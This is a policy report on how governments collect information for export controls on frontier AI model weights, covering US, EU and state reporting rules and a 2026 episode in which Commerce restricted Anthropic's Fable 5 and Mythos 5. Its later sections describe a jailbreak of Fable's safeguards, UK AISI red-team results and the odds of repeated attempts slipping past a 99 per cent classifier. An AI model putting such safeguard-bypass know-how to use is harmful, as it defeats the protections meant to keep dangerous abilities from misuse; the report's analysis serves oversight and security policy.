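In 2024 BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025. The main reporting duties now come from the European Union and three US states, whose legislators were concerned with public safety rather than exports.

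### Facts that only the developer has

To apply a compute threshold, an official needs the total compute used in training and the logs that support that figure. Outsiders have to guess at utilisation, and in the earlier example that guess alone could put the model above or below the American threshold.

The developer must also list the models it used to build the new one. In the earlier example, an official who saw only the distilled student's training total would have cleared it, although 4E091 covered it because of its teacher. The list would also show whether a company started from published weights and could use the exemption for modified models.

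Test results help officials decide whether a model might cross a capability threshold and whether it needs a deeper test. Developers must also report the test conditions, since a low score means little without them.

Officials can tell from a list of where the developer keeps copies whether it has already exported the weights and whether it needed a licence. The country may be enough for licensing, but an inspector needs to know the building. Officials also need to know who can open the weights file so that they can apply the deemed-export rule. The 2025 rule waived the deemed-export requirement for employees of American and many allied companies, so officials would also have had to ask who employed each person, including any contractors who ran the servers.

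A report of a theft will usually come too late to stop it, since copying the weights can take less than an hour. The report can still help officials decide whether to withdraw permission for other copies at the same site and whether to warn likely targets. Officials also need advance notice of plans to publish a model's weights, because they cannot control the weights afterwards.

### The American reporting rule that never took effect

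In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, either as built or after easy modification.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president make sure American industry can supply the country's defence. The act also lets the government demand reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. BIS argued in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of military equipment were already using AI, so the government had to know which companies were developing the strongest models, how reliable the models were and how well the companies protected them.

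BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified. The rule it proposed that September would have made reporting permanent. Every quarter, a company would have had to e-mail BIS if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. The same requirement would have applied to owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example reach only a fifth of that speed, so their owner would have had to report only if its training run exceeded 10^26 operations.

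BIS would then have sent questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to supply anything missing from its answer and seven days to clarify a point. After its first report, it would have had to keep writing to BIS until it had confirmed for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing to report. The rule would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including their foreign branches, and to anyone else in the United States.

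A quarterly cycle is slow compared with a training run. If a company had decided on 20 April to start a large run immediately, its next notification would have been due on 15 July. Even if BIS had sent its questions that day, the answers could have arrived as late as 14 August, almost four months after the decision, when a short run might already be over. The six-month forecast would have reduced this problem for companies that planned ahead.

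The most useful questions for a control on weights were about who owned and held the weights and how those parties protected them. BIS also wanted the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. These topics were a minimum, so BIS could also have asked for the location of every copy. But the proposal set no separate deadline for reporting a theft. It would also have missed the distilled student, whose own training was far too small to trigger a report.

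President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. BIS had listed model weights as a controlled item only a week earlier. For that week, the United States had both a control on weights and an order to collect the information the control required, but neither was working yet.

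A new administration could try again to require reports under the Defense Production Act, but Congress has to renew most of the act's powers periodically. The Export Control Reform Act would be a more natural basis for reports that support licensing decisions, and BIS already collects reports on encryption products under export law.

### What the European Union requires

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the condition for systemic risk (presumed if training used more than 10^25 operations), or once the developer knows that it will. Developers know their compute budgets in advance, so the two weeks can begin before training does. For a 150-day run like the one in the example, the Commission could have nearly five months' notice before the model is finished.

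The developer must also keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation covers the model's design and number of parameters, the training data, the computing power used and, for models with systemic risk, the test results.

Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, developers that sign the safety chapter give the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it, or a few weeks later in some cases. The report explains how they built and tested the model and how they secure it. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act, but has to show compliance in its own way.

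The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets the deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Theft of the weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if it has hurt no one.

The code also asks developers to record every stored copy of their unreleased weights in an internal register, or to protect the weights equally well in some other way. An export-control office would need such a register. Under the code, the developer keeps the register, but the Commission could presumably ask for it.

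The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete or misleading answers.

These reports go to the AI Office, but the member states' authorities decide on export licences. A European control on weights would therefore need a lawful way to pass the information to them. The Act applies to models that developers place on the EU market, so a model that an American company keeps for its own use may never appear in the Commission's files.

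### What California, New York and Illinois require

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the law has applied since January 2026. New York rewrote its RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

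All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The table lists the main reports to government under these laws and the EU rules.

| Report and content | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification: evidence that the model meets the condition | Systemic risk, with a presumption above 10^25 operations | Two weeks | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
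| EU incident report: what happened and possible remedies | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California incident report: date, reasons it qualifies, short description | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million |
| New York incident report: same content | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
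| Illinois incident report: same content | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| State risk summary: catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models | Any such assessment | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Same state offices | Same as for incidents |
| New York and Illinois disclosure statement: a large developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts | Developing, deploying or operating a model in the state | Before starting; renewal every two years in New York, yearly in Illinois | Same state offices | $1,000 a day |

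In all three states, a developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The definition of a critical safety incident makes these reports much less useful for export control. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The California and Illinois laws have the same limit. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and used them for espionage, the developer would probably not have to report the theft in any of the three states.

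New York's legislature originally passed a wider reporting duty. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have given developers 72 hours to report theft, accidental release or "escape" of the weights if the event provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been harmed. The bill also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The 2026 amendments replaced all these provisions before they took effect.

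The state laws would miss ordinary exports too. Developers have to publish a transparency report when they "deploy" a model, which the New York law defines as making it available to a third party. A laboratory that copies its weights to its own server abroad exports them without deploying the model, so the copy does not trigger a report. When a report is due, it contains release dates, supported languages, intended uses and, from large developers, summaries of risk assessments, but it does not have to give the training total or the location of the weights.

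The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois identify companies rather than models, so they would give an export-control office only the names of the large developers and a contact for each.

New York's new office could close some of the gaps. The law lets it consider further reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency, and a duty to report any theft of weights seems to fit. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the California agency that receives the reports has no such broad rule-making power. The firm also warns that both states' laws could be prime targets for the federal government, because a presidential order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

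A state office that learned of a stolen model could pass the report on. California's statute lets officials send reports to the federal government, though they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and national security. Illinois has a similar rule, and New York lets its office share reports with other government bodies. None of these provisions requires anyone to inform BIS.

### The White House Accord

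On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). None of these commitments requires the companies to report to the government. The accord is voluntary, and the government cannot enforce it in court.

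Illinois also relies on auditors, but requires more disclosure. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow their published safety framework, which must cover the protection of unreleased weights. They must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days and send it to the state. Under the accord, an auditor who found an unrecorded copy of the weights could take the matter to the board, but the public terms do not require the company to tell anyone else.

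### How much of this an export control could use

| Fact | BIS proposal of 2024 | EU Act and code | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Notice above 10^26; details if BIS asked | Notice above 10^25; exact figure on request | No figure |
| Models it was built from | If BIS asked | Partly, in the model report | No |
| Test results | Yes | Yes | Summaries from large developers |
| Location of copies | Who holds the weights; places if BIS asked | Internal register, probably available on request | No |
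| People with access | Security measures; names if BIS asked | Security measures; names probably on request | General security practices only |
| Theft of weights | No urgent report | Within five days under the code | Only after death or injury |

The EU rules come closest to what export controls on model weights need. The notification is early enough to be useful, the threshold is low enough to work as a filter, and developers that follow the code report thefts within days. But an American licensing officer cannot rely on these reports, because they go to the European Commission, which must keep them confidential.

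The reports required by the state laws are more useful for learning about accidents than about exports. They could alert officials to a model that had caused serious harm, and the quarterly summaries might describe dangerous abilities in unreleased models. To apply a rule like 4E091, BIS would still have to ask each developer how much computation it used to train the model, which earlier models it was built from, and where every copy is located.

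### Encryption reports as a precedent

BIS already runs a reporting system for encryption products. Section 740.17 of the EAR lets companies export most of these products without an individual licence, under conditions that depend on how sensitive the product is.

The exporter classifies ordinary products itself and can start selling them at once. By 1 February it sends BIS and the NSA a list of the products it classified in the previous year, with each one's name, model number, manufacturer, control-list code and type. Since 2021 BIS has excused most mass-market products from this report.

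High-capacity network equipment, unpublished source code and some other products need a review before export. The company sends BIS a classification request with technical details and must wait 30 days before exporting to most destinations outside a group of close allies. For many of these products, it must then report twice a year what it sold, how much and to whom.

BIS could design a similar system for weights. A developer whose model was well below the line would submit a yearly list. A developer whose model was near or above the line would file a report before the first copy left the country. It could then use certain foreign data centres without separate licences, as long as it kept reporting. Companies would have a reason to file, because without the report they would lose the exception and need a licence for each export. The NSA's involvement would also suit this system, since its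 director already decides which models are covered frontier models.

Encryption sales can be reported months after shipment, which would be too late for weights. A sales report in August on a router shipped in January is good enough because the buyer can't copy the router. Officials would have to know about each new foreign location for a weights file before the transfer.

Self-classification is also less reliable for models than for encryption products. A second engineer would agree with the exporter about a product's key length, but might disagree about a model's total training compute or test score. BIS could accept self-classification for models far below the control threshold, but would have to review those near it.

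Model updates also make reporting difficult, because another round of reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities under the same product name. The developer would therefore have to report further training above a stated size, even if customers saw no new version. By contrast, an exporter that only lengthens the keys in a reviewed encryption product can report the change without repeating the review.

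Because there are few developers, BIS could review their reports closely. It cannot do this with encryption reports, which come from a great many companies. In 2024 BIS expected its AI rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies, so an official could read every report and call its author.

### Trade secrets and leaks

A developer's competitors could learn a lot from its reports. If they knew that a model had 400 billion parameters and took 9.6 × 10^25 operations to train, they could divide the operations by six times the number of parameters to find that the developer had trained it on about 40 trillion tokens. BIS could reduce this risk by collecting only the total number of operations and the method of calculation, and leaving the other figures in the developer's files until someone had to check them.

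Confidentiality rules limit what governments can deliberately disclose. Under the Defense Production Act, BIS could not have published the companies' answers unless the president decided that withholding them harmed the national defence. The three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. CalMatters (2025) reports that in California, even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. As a result, outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the offices use the information.

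Such rules don't protect against a break-in. A single file listing every copy of the leading models' weights, with the security around each, would be very useful to a thief. In its 2024 proposal, BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it, but told companies to send their notifications to an ordinary e-mail address.

The safest option is for BIS to collect less information. It could require the developer to keep a full register of copies but report only the number in each country. Inspectors could read the register at the developer's offices. Anyone who broke into BIS's systems would then find no addresses, though officials would have to wait a little longer to get one.

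### The burden on small firms

BIS estimated that its quarterly reports would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or a sixth of one employee's working year. A company that spends $140 million on computing for one model, the earlier estimate for reaching 10^26 operations, can easily afford that. BIS's estimate may be too low, but the reports would still be affordable unless it were wrong by a very large factor.

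The reporting burden would be heavier if the threshold were lower or if every jurisdiction required a different form. New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incidents if the developer sends the state a copy of each report. California and Illinois have similar provisions, so a well-designed federal rule could reduce total paperwork.

The states' revenue test is a poor template for export control because it exempts a company with $400 million in revenue from reporting its risk assessments, even if the company has trained one of the most dangerous models in the country. A thief would want the weights regardless of the company's revenue. A compute threshold with a short form for the least capable models would protect small firms while still covering such a developer.

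### Reasons to under-report

A developer that expects its report to trigger a licence requirement has a reason to keep the numbers low. In the earlier example, it could honestly report the lower estimate, based on the model's design, and leave out the higher one, based on its chips. BIS could prevent this by requiring both figures whenever either comes within, say, 30 per cent of the threshold.

Incident deadlines also give developers a reason not to look for incidents. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has occurred, so a company that rarely examines its access logs will rarely have to report. No reporting deadline would have shortened the week that OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The rules would also have to require developers to keep and examine the logs, and officials would have to check that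 they did.

The size of the penalty also matters. A fine of $1 million is less than 1 per cent of the computing cost of the $140 million model. At the EU's maximum rate, a company with €20 billion in turnover could pay €600 million. A further weakness of the state laws is that smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but the New York law provides the large fines only for large developers. The pre-enactment version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* had the same gap.

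Employees may reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. The Illinois bill protects staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the storage servers and notices a copy of the weights in a country where it should not be would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

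## Getting a quick ruling on whether a model is controlled

Developers give officials the facts about a model in their reports, but they also need a ruling from those officials. Before a developer copies a weights file to a server in Dublin, it has to know whether the copy requires a licence. It may want to release the model that week, so it needs the ruling quickly.

US export law provides five ways to determine whether a model is controlled. A company can classify its model itself, ask BIS for a classification, or ask for an advisory opinion. The government can send the company a letter that imposes a licence requirement, or create a temporary entry on the control list. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter, and Anthropic switched off its two strongest models for all users worldwide.

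### The five routes

Most exporters classify their own products. They compare each product with the control list, record their reasoning and act on it. Nobody in government has to agree, so this takes only as long as the engineering work. But an exporter's conclusion does not bind BIS, and the exporter can face a civil penalty even for an honest mistake.

A company that is unsure can file a classification request with technical details, and BIS replies with the control-list code. It can ask for an advisory opinion on questions the list can't settle, such as whether a planned transaction needs a licence or whether BIS would be likely to grant one. Section 750.2 of the EAR gives BIS 14 calendar days for a classification and 30 for an opinion. It is safer to allow longer, because BIS may ask questions and missing the deadline has no consequence. For many encryption products, however, a company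 may export without an answer after 30 days, unless BIS has paused the waiting period.

Both kinds of ruling apply only to the facts the company described, and neither authorizes exports. A developer that got a ruling in March and trained the model further with reinforcement learning in April would have to ask again.

BIS can tell one company, usually in a private "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for certain exports, even if the control list doesn't require one. The requirement takes effect immediately and has no end date. In April 2025 BIS used such a letter to stop Nvidia selling its H20 chip to China. According to the National Law Review, the only public record was Nvidia's stock-market filing, and sales resumed that July without any public document.

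The fifth route, ECCN 0Y521, is a holding category for items that BIS wants to control before it has worked out a permanent entry. BIS needs the agreement of the Defense and State Departments to use it. BIS publishes the entry, so every company can read it. The entry lapses after a year unless BIS renews it or moves the item elsewhere on the list. In January 2020 BIS used the category for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. In a briefing on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also use the category for AI models once BIS has identified the technical features that worry it.

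| Route | Who starts it | Deadline | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-classification | Company | None | Does not bind BIS; the company bears the risk of a mistake |
| Classification request | Company | 14 days | BIS's reading of the list for the item described |
| Advisory opinion | Company | 30 days | BIS's reading of the rules for the facts described; no promise of a licence |
| Is-informed letter | BIS | None; starts at once | Binds the company that receives it |
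| 0Y521 entry | BIS, with Defense and State | Lapses after a year unless renewed | Binds everyone |

The rulings a company can request itself now give little useful information about model weights. BIS removed 4E091 in November 2026, so it would probably classify the weights of any closed model as EAR99, the label for items that the regulations cover but the list does not describe. The developer's main worry is that a letter might arrive the following week, which no classification can rule out.

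### From the letter to Fable's return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, then found a way round Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak), and the government learned of their report.

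At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

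Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Some law firms have since written that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The figure seems to come from one unnamed source close to the company, in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. That source was describing an initial phone call in which officials asked Anthropic to take Fable down within 90 minutes, not the terms of the letter. Anthropic says the order took effect immediately.

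Mythos came back before Fable, although it has fewer safeguards, probably because Anthropic knew exactly who was using it. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for the organisations on an attached list and for foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable stayed under the original restriction.

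On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes his third letter. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The letter gave no criteria for reimposing it and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

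Mythos remained restricted after the licence requirement ended. In late July the National Law Review described it as available only to approved American institutions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it again limited access to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. These restrictions do not show that an export control was still in force, because Anthropic had planned a restricted release from the start. But the company was still consulting the government about which partners to add.

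### What the two sides dispute

In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Officials who spoke to reporters talked mostly about the jailbreak and Anthropic's response to it. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. Sacks described the letter as a last resort.

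By contrast, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company understood the technique to consist essentially of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

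| Disputed point | Account less favourable to Anthropic | Account more favourable to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the first calls | It refused to fix or withdraw the model (Sacks); it brushed off the concerns (one source, FOX Business) | It received no details and never refused a fix (one source close to the company, FOX Business) |
| What the jailbreak opened up | Mythos's full hacking abilities (administration officials, FOX Business) | Routine defensive work that other models can do (Anthropic) |
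| Approval before launch | Officials expected more of the company, given what they had told it beforehand (FOX Business) | The government tested Fable and approved its release (one person close to the company, Miami Herald) |

A China-linked group reportedly gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that the report rests on a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter. If the report is true, that access would fit the military-intelligence ground much better than the jailbreak does.

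A jailbreak is as useful to a criminal in Ohio as to an officer in Moscow, but a rule about foreign nationals does not stop the criminal in Ohio. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the letter probably targeted foreign nationals because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. Americans also lost access to Fable, but only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals.

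### Who tested the models

Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said none of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. UK AISI reported coming fairly close. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, wrote on 9 June that the team had obtained malicious answers to single questions within hours, and that after two more days the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of a hacking task. SiliconANGLE (2026) at first linked the order to this work, but Anthropic later identified Amazon's report as the cause.

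After the letter arrived, Anthropic gave Amazon's task to other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do this too, even its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's prompts could check it because the other models were already available.

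Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that it blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. At exactly 99 per cent, someone making 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through may lack the detail an attacker needs. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

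The government has not published its own evidence. At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said the decision came from an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the issue with the White House. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, the case for the 12 June letter looks weaker. On the public record, the government lifted the restriction after Anthropic had built the new classifier, CAISI had tested it and the company had made its three promises. Outsiders can't tell which of these mattered most.

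### Is a model "technology"?

Lutnick relied on two powers. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS impose a licence requirement by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for finding such a risk, but knows of no precedent for extending the section to every foreigner in every country.

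The regulations cover goods, software and technology, and they define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Weights fit the technology category best. Rozenshtein, a law professor, calls them the actual technology item, and *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, agrees that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, and he did not identify any item that they were needed to develop or use.

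Rozenshtein also considers whether a model's answers could count as technology. Instructions for breaking into a network might count if someone needs them to use hacking tools that the EAR already control. On that theory, BIS could restrict some of Fable's answers, but not ordinary ones such as a translated menu. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models, not particular answers, and that the answers did not yet exist when he wrote.

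### Is a query an export?

Even if a model counts as technology, there is no export until the company sends it abroad or releases it to a foreigner. BIS addressed remote access in three advisory opinions, which covered rented computing power (2009), foreign staff who run a cloud provider's systems (2011) and software that customers use over the internet (2014). Mayer Brown reads them together to mean that remote use is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on BIS's website in June.

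The Harvard essay also compares using Fable with receiving ordinary software. Under the EAR, a company can give a foreigner in the United States a working copy of a program's object code, the version a computer runs, without this counting as a deemed export. A Fable user receives much less, since the model file stays on the provider's servers.

The government's best reply is that a rival can distil a model by querying it and training another model on the answers, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. Access to a model can therefore reveal part of what a control on its weights protects. The Harvard essay answers that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, yet the regulations exempt object code. Distillation would be a better reason to limit bulk querying than to ban one Canadian engineer from asking for help with a program.

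Congress has not settled whether BIS can control remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The vote suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked this power, but legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have. BIS can also change its interpretation, as it did for rented chips in November.

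On these arguments, the ban on foreign users had a doubtful basis, but a letter about the weights alone would have had a fairly sound one. That letter would have covered foreign employees who can open the weights file and copies on foreign servers. The public could have kept using Fable, although Rozenshtein warns that the letter might have locked out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the flaw.

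Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that makes tools for litigators, employs Canadian developers in Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June and called the harm from the directive "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion asked the court to set the directive aside, arguing that it exceeds the government's powers under the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

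Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* seems to have appeared by early December. The court may decide that it has nothing left to stop. Legion could answer that Commerce expressly kept the right to do the same thing again, and that an 18-day ban will always end before a court can rule. The 2018 statute also exempts export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so Legion would probably have to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it judged the evidence badly.

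### A procedure that takes days

The government and the developers could have avoided much of the trouble in June by making arrangements beforehand. A better procedure would help both a developer that wants a ruling before it exports and an official who has just heard of a dangerous flaw.

BIS and CAISI would keep a technically trained officer on call, and each leading developer would name an engineer who can be reached at any hour. One official told FOX Business that when the government called on 12 June, the company claimed its chief executive was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. A named contact and a call log would prevent this kind of dispute.

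A **minimum evidence file** would identify the exact version of the model and its safeguards, and contain the prompts, the outputs, and the number of attempts and successes. It would also show what older and published models do with the same prompts, because officials can't otherwise tell whether a danger is new.

To judge how serious a jailbreak is, the file could use four measures that Anthropic has proposed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The overall rating depends heavily on how officials combine the scores. If Anthropic described Amazon's technique correctly, it added almost nothing to what other models could do, but anyone could have thought of it and used it. On a scale from 0 to 3, it might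 score 0, 1, 3 and 3. Averaging these scores gives 1.75, which looks moderately serious, while multiplying them gives zero. Zero is the more sensible result because a technique that adds no ability does no extra harm, however easy it is to use.

**BIS would give the developer an interim answer within 72 hours.** The answer would be that the developer needs no licence for now, that it needs one for stated exports, or that temporary limits apply while testing continues. The developer could rely on this answer until BIS replaced it. If BIS missed the deadline, a developer that had asked for a ruling could go ahead, as under the encryption rules, and any limit the government had imposed would end. BIS could extend the deadline once, by seven days, by giving a written reason, so that a dangerous model would not get through just because BIS was busy.

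Officials would choose the mildest temporary limit that deals with the harm. They could have the developer block one type of request, allow access only to known customers, or keep the weights where they are. They could order a full shutdown only if nothing less would work. Every limit would expire after ten days unless BIS renewed it based on new findings.

On the day a limit begins, the developer would receive a written statement of the legal basis, the facts and the conditions for lifting the limit. Any classified details would go in an annex for cleared staff. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for much of this in June. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked which tests the decision was based on, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, what would end the restriction and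 who would decide.

The EAR already let people appeal many BIS decisions to the under secretary, who has no fixed deadline to reply. In June that would have meant asking Kessler to overrule Lutnick, his superior. A small, security-cleared panel from outside the Commerce Department, with at least one technical expert, could instead decide appeals within five working days. The limit would stay in force until the panel decided.

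Within 30 days BIS would publish a short summary of the type of model, the ability, the test and the outcome, without names or prompts. The three opinions on cloud computing show why publication is useful. BIS wrote them to answer particular questions, but a whole industry relied on them for years because it could read them. Removing names would not have hidden Anthropic's identity in June, but it would protect a developer that asks about an unreleased model.

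### The June case under this procedure

| Date | What happened | Under the proposed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 12 June | Phone calls, then a licence requirement for all foreign access | Officials send Amazon's prompts and outputs to Anthropic's engineer; Fable stops answering security-related requests; Mythos's partners keep access |
| Monday 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet Commerce officials | BIS gives an interim answer, based on tests of Fable and older models |
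| Monday 22 June | Both models still offline | Any limit ends unless BIS has renewed it; the panel decides any appeal filed on the 15th |
| Friday 26 June | Listed organisations regain Mythos | No change needed, since they never lost it |
| Tuesday 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Fable has probably been back to normal for a week or more |
| By mid-July | No official findings published | BIS publishes an anonymised summary |

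Anthropic could probably have blocked security-related requests on the first evening. Fable's classifiers already screened for them, and Anthropic could have set those classifiers to refuse far more requests while it worked on a better classifier. Programmers would have lost a useful tool for a few days, but the other users in a customer base that Anthropic puts in the hundreds of millions would hardly have noticed.

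The procedure would also have worked whichever side was right about the facts. If Anthropic was right, CAISI could have run Amazon's prompts on half a dozen models over the weekend, found that they gave the same results, and ended the limit on Monday. If officials were right that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's full abilities, Fable would have done things in those tests that the older models could not, and the limit would have continued on evidence that Anthropic had seen. If the company had refused to cooperate, BIS could still have sent its letter, supported by a record of the refusal.

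### Acting first and explaining later

In some emergencies even a weekend is too long to wait, because no later ruling can bring back a stolen weights file. Hoefer thinks critics underrate this point, since a government that waits for proof that an ability is new may act too late. Advance warning of a ban could also prompt a hostile buyer to hurry, or a company to release its model before the ban starts. If officials publish a jailbreak, other people will use it. Partners such as Amazon may stop passing on what they find if their reports become public.

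Letters suit such cases because BIS can send one without drafting a rule or waiting for other departments. Kessler told the House committee that the June letter had required no interagency review. According to S&P Global, he also warned that BIS can restrict a model's spread if its developer avoids the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409. The threat of a letter may well make that review work better.

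Speed matters most when the weights themselves are about to leave the country. A hosted model is less urgent because the developer can change its filters or switch it off at any time, and the evidence from June concerned a hosted model. A hosted model can still cause irreversible harm, such as a completed break-in or a distilled copy, so a limit on dangerous requests may have to start before testing is finished. That justifies imposing a limit quickly, but not keeping it for 18 days or withholding the evidence from the company that has to fix the fault.

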